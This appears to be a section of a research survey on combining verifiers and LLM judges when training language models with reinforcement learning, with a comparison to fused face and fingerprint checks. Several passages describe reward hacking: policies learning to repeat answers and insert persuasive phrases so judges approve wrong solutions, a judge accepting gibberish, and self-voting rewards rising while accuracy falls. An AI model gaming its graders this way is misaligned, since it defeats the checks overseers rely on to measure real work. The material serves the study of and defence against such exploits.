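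### Several judges in one training run

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without giving the verifier the answers. The verifier was a language model that read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the policy judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In longer runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the policy had learned to repeat its answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

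Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy itself and models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. Because each reward was the logarithm of the probability a judge gave to "Yes", a single very low probability lowered the average sharply. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 0.1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 16%. The policy therefore had to find solutions that most of the judges endorsed, and it did so even though the judges came from different developers.

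Showing the judge the correct answer on just 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse. Egashira and colleagues, by contrast, needed an exact check at every second step to stop the "python" exploit. The form of the reward may explain part of the difference. A judge shown the answer can assign a wrong solution a very low probability, which the logarithm turns into a large penalty. Rentschler and Roberts did not divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which would have cancelled much of that penalty. They did not test this explanation.

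### Combining different kinds of check

Verifiers that examine different properties are less likely to share a flaw, but the rule for combining their results can undo this advantage. For example, multibiometric systems check two or more traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, and many people wrongly assumed that an attacker would have to fake all of them.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) tested this assumption with face and fingerprint scores from 517 users. For each trait, the system calculated how much more likely the score was for the real owner than for an impostor, then multiplied the two ratios. Its threshold accepted 90% of owners and 0.1% of ordinary impostors. To simulate a perfect fake, the researchers replaced an impostor's score on one trait with the owner's. The false accept rate rose to 10% with a fake face and about 70% with a fake fingerprint,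 because strong evidence from the faked trait could outweigh the mismatch on the other.

Fakes made in practice are usually less convincing. In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) placed them on a scale where 0 is an ordinary impostor's average score and 1 is the owner's average score. Groups of fake fingerprints averaged 0.08 to 0.40, depending on the material, and groups of fake faces averaged 0.38 to 0.91. The 70% figure therefore assumes much better fake fingerprints than those they examined, while the 10% figure for faces is closer to what a good photograph might achieve.

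Requiring each trait to pass its own threshold would force the attacker to fake both. But if each matcher independently rejects the owner 5% of the time, the combined system rejects them 9.75% of the time. Biggio and colleagues instead design fusion rules that treat likely fakes as another kind of impostor, which lets the designer give up some convenience to better resist particular attacks.

The same choice arises when developers pair an exact check with a language-model judge. In the MATH-500 comparison from Gupta and Joshi's survey, the false accept and false reject rates were 0% and 10.4% for the matcher, and 33.6% and 16.2% for the judge. If their errors are independent, the two combinations give:

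| Rule | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if either accepts | 33.6% | 1.7% |
| Accept only if both accept | 0% | 24.9% |

Developers often use the first rule as a cascade, in which the judge reads only the answers the matcher rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that one such cascade, TinyV, improved the trained model's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. The hybrid verifier in *From Accuracy to Robustness* added 25.7% to training time.

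Under this rule, a policy has to fool only the judge. When the hybrid verifier's fine-tuned judge began to accept gibberish, the matcher's correct rejections gave no protection, because every answer the matcher rejected went on to the judge.

Requiring both to accept would block that exploit, but adding a judge to a matcher that makes no false accepts only increases false rejects. The stricter rule is more useful when the exact check can also accept wrong answers. For example, a GPU kernel that returns only zeros can pass a numerical tolerance check, but a judge reading the code may notice that it does no calculation.

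### Tests in training and tests offline

Many results on ensembles come from fixed outputs, which give a policy no chance to adapt:

| Combination | Tested on a policy in training? |
|---|---|
| Several reward models, using the mean, minimum or disagreement penalty | Yes |
| Weight-averaged reward models | Yes |
| Average of several language-model judges | Yes, on school mathematics |
| Exact matcher followed by a judge | Yes, on mathematics |
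| Kohli's nine-judge panel | No |
| Methods that correct for correlated judges | No |
| Fused biometrics | Not applicable; researchers simulated fakes |

Some developers also train a policy on a majority vote of its own answers. In this ensemble, every voter is the same model, so a mistake the model usually makes wins the vote. In one run Gupta and Joshi describe, the accuracy of these rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

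Adding a different kind of check worked much better. In another cited study, the majority answer also had to pass a check by Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when training used the known answers. Even an unreliable outside check can help if it only adjusts the vote. Only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were correct, yet using it to weight the votes beat a plain majority on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verifier to discard answers made the results worse.
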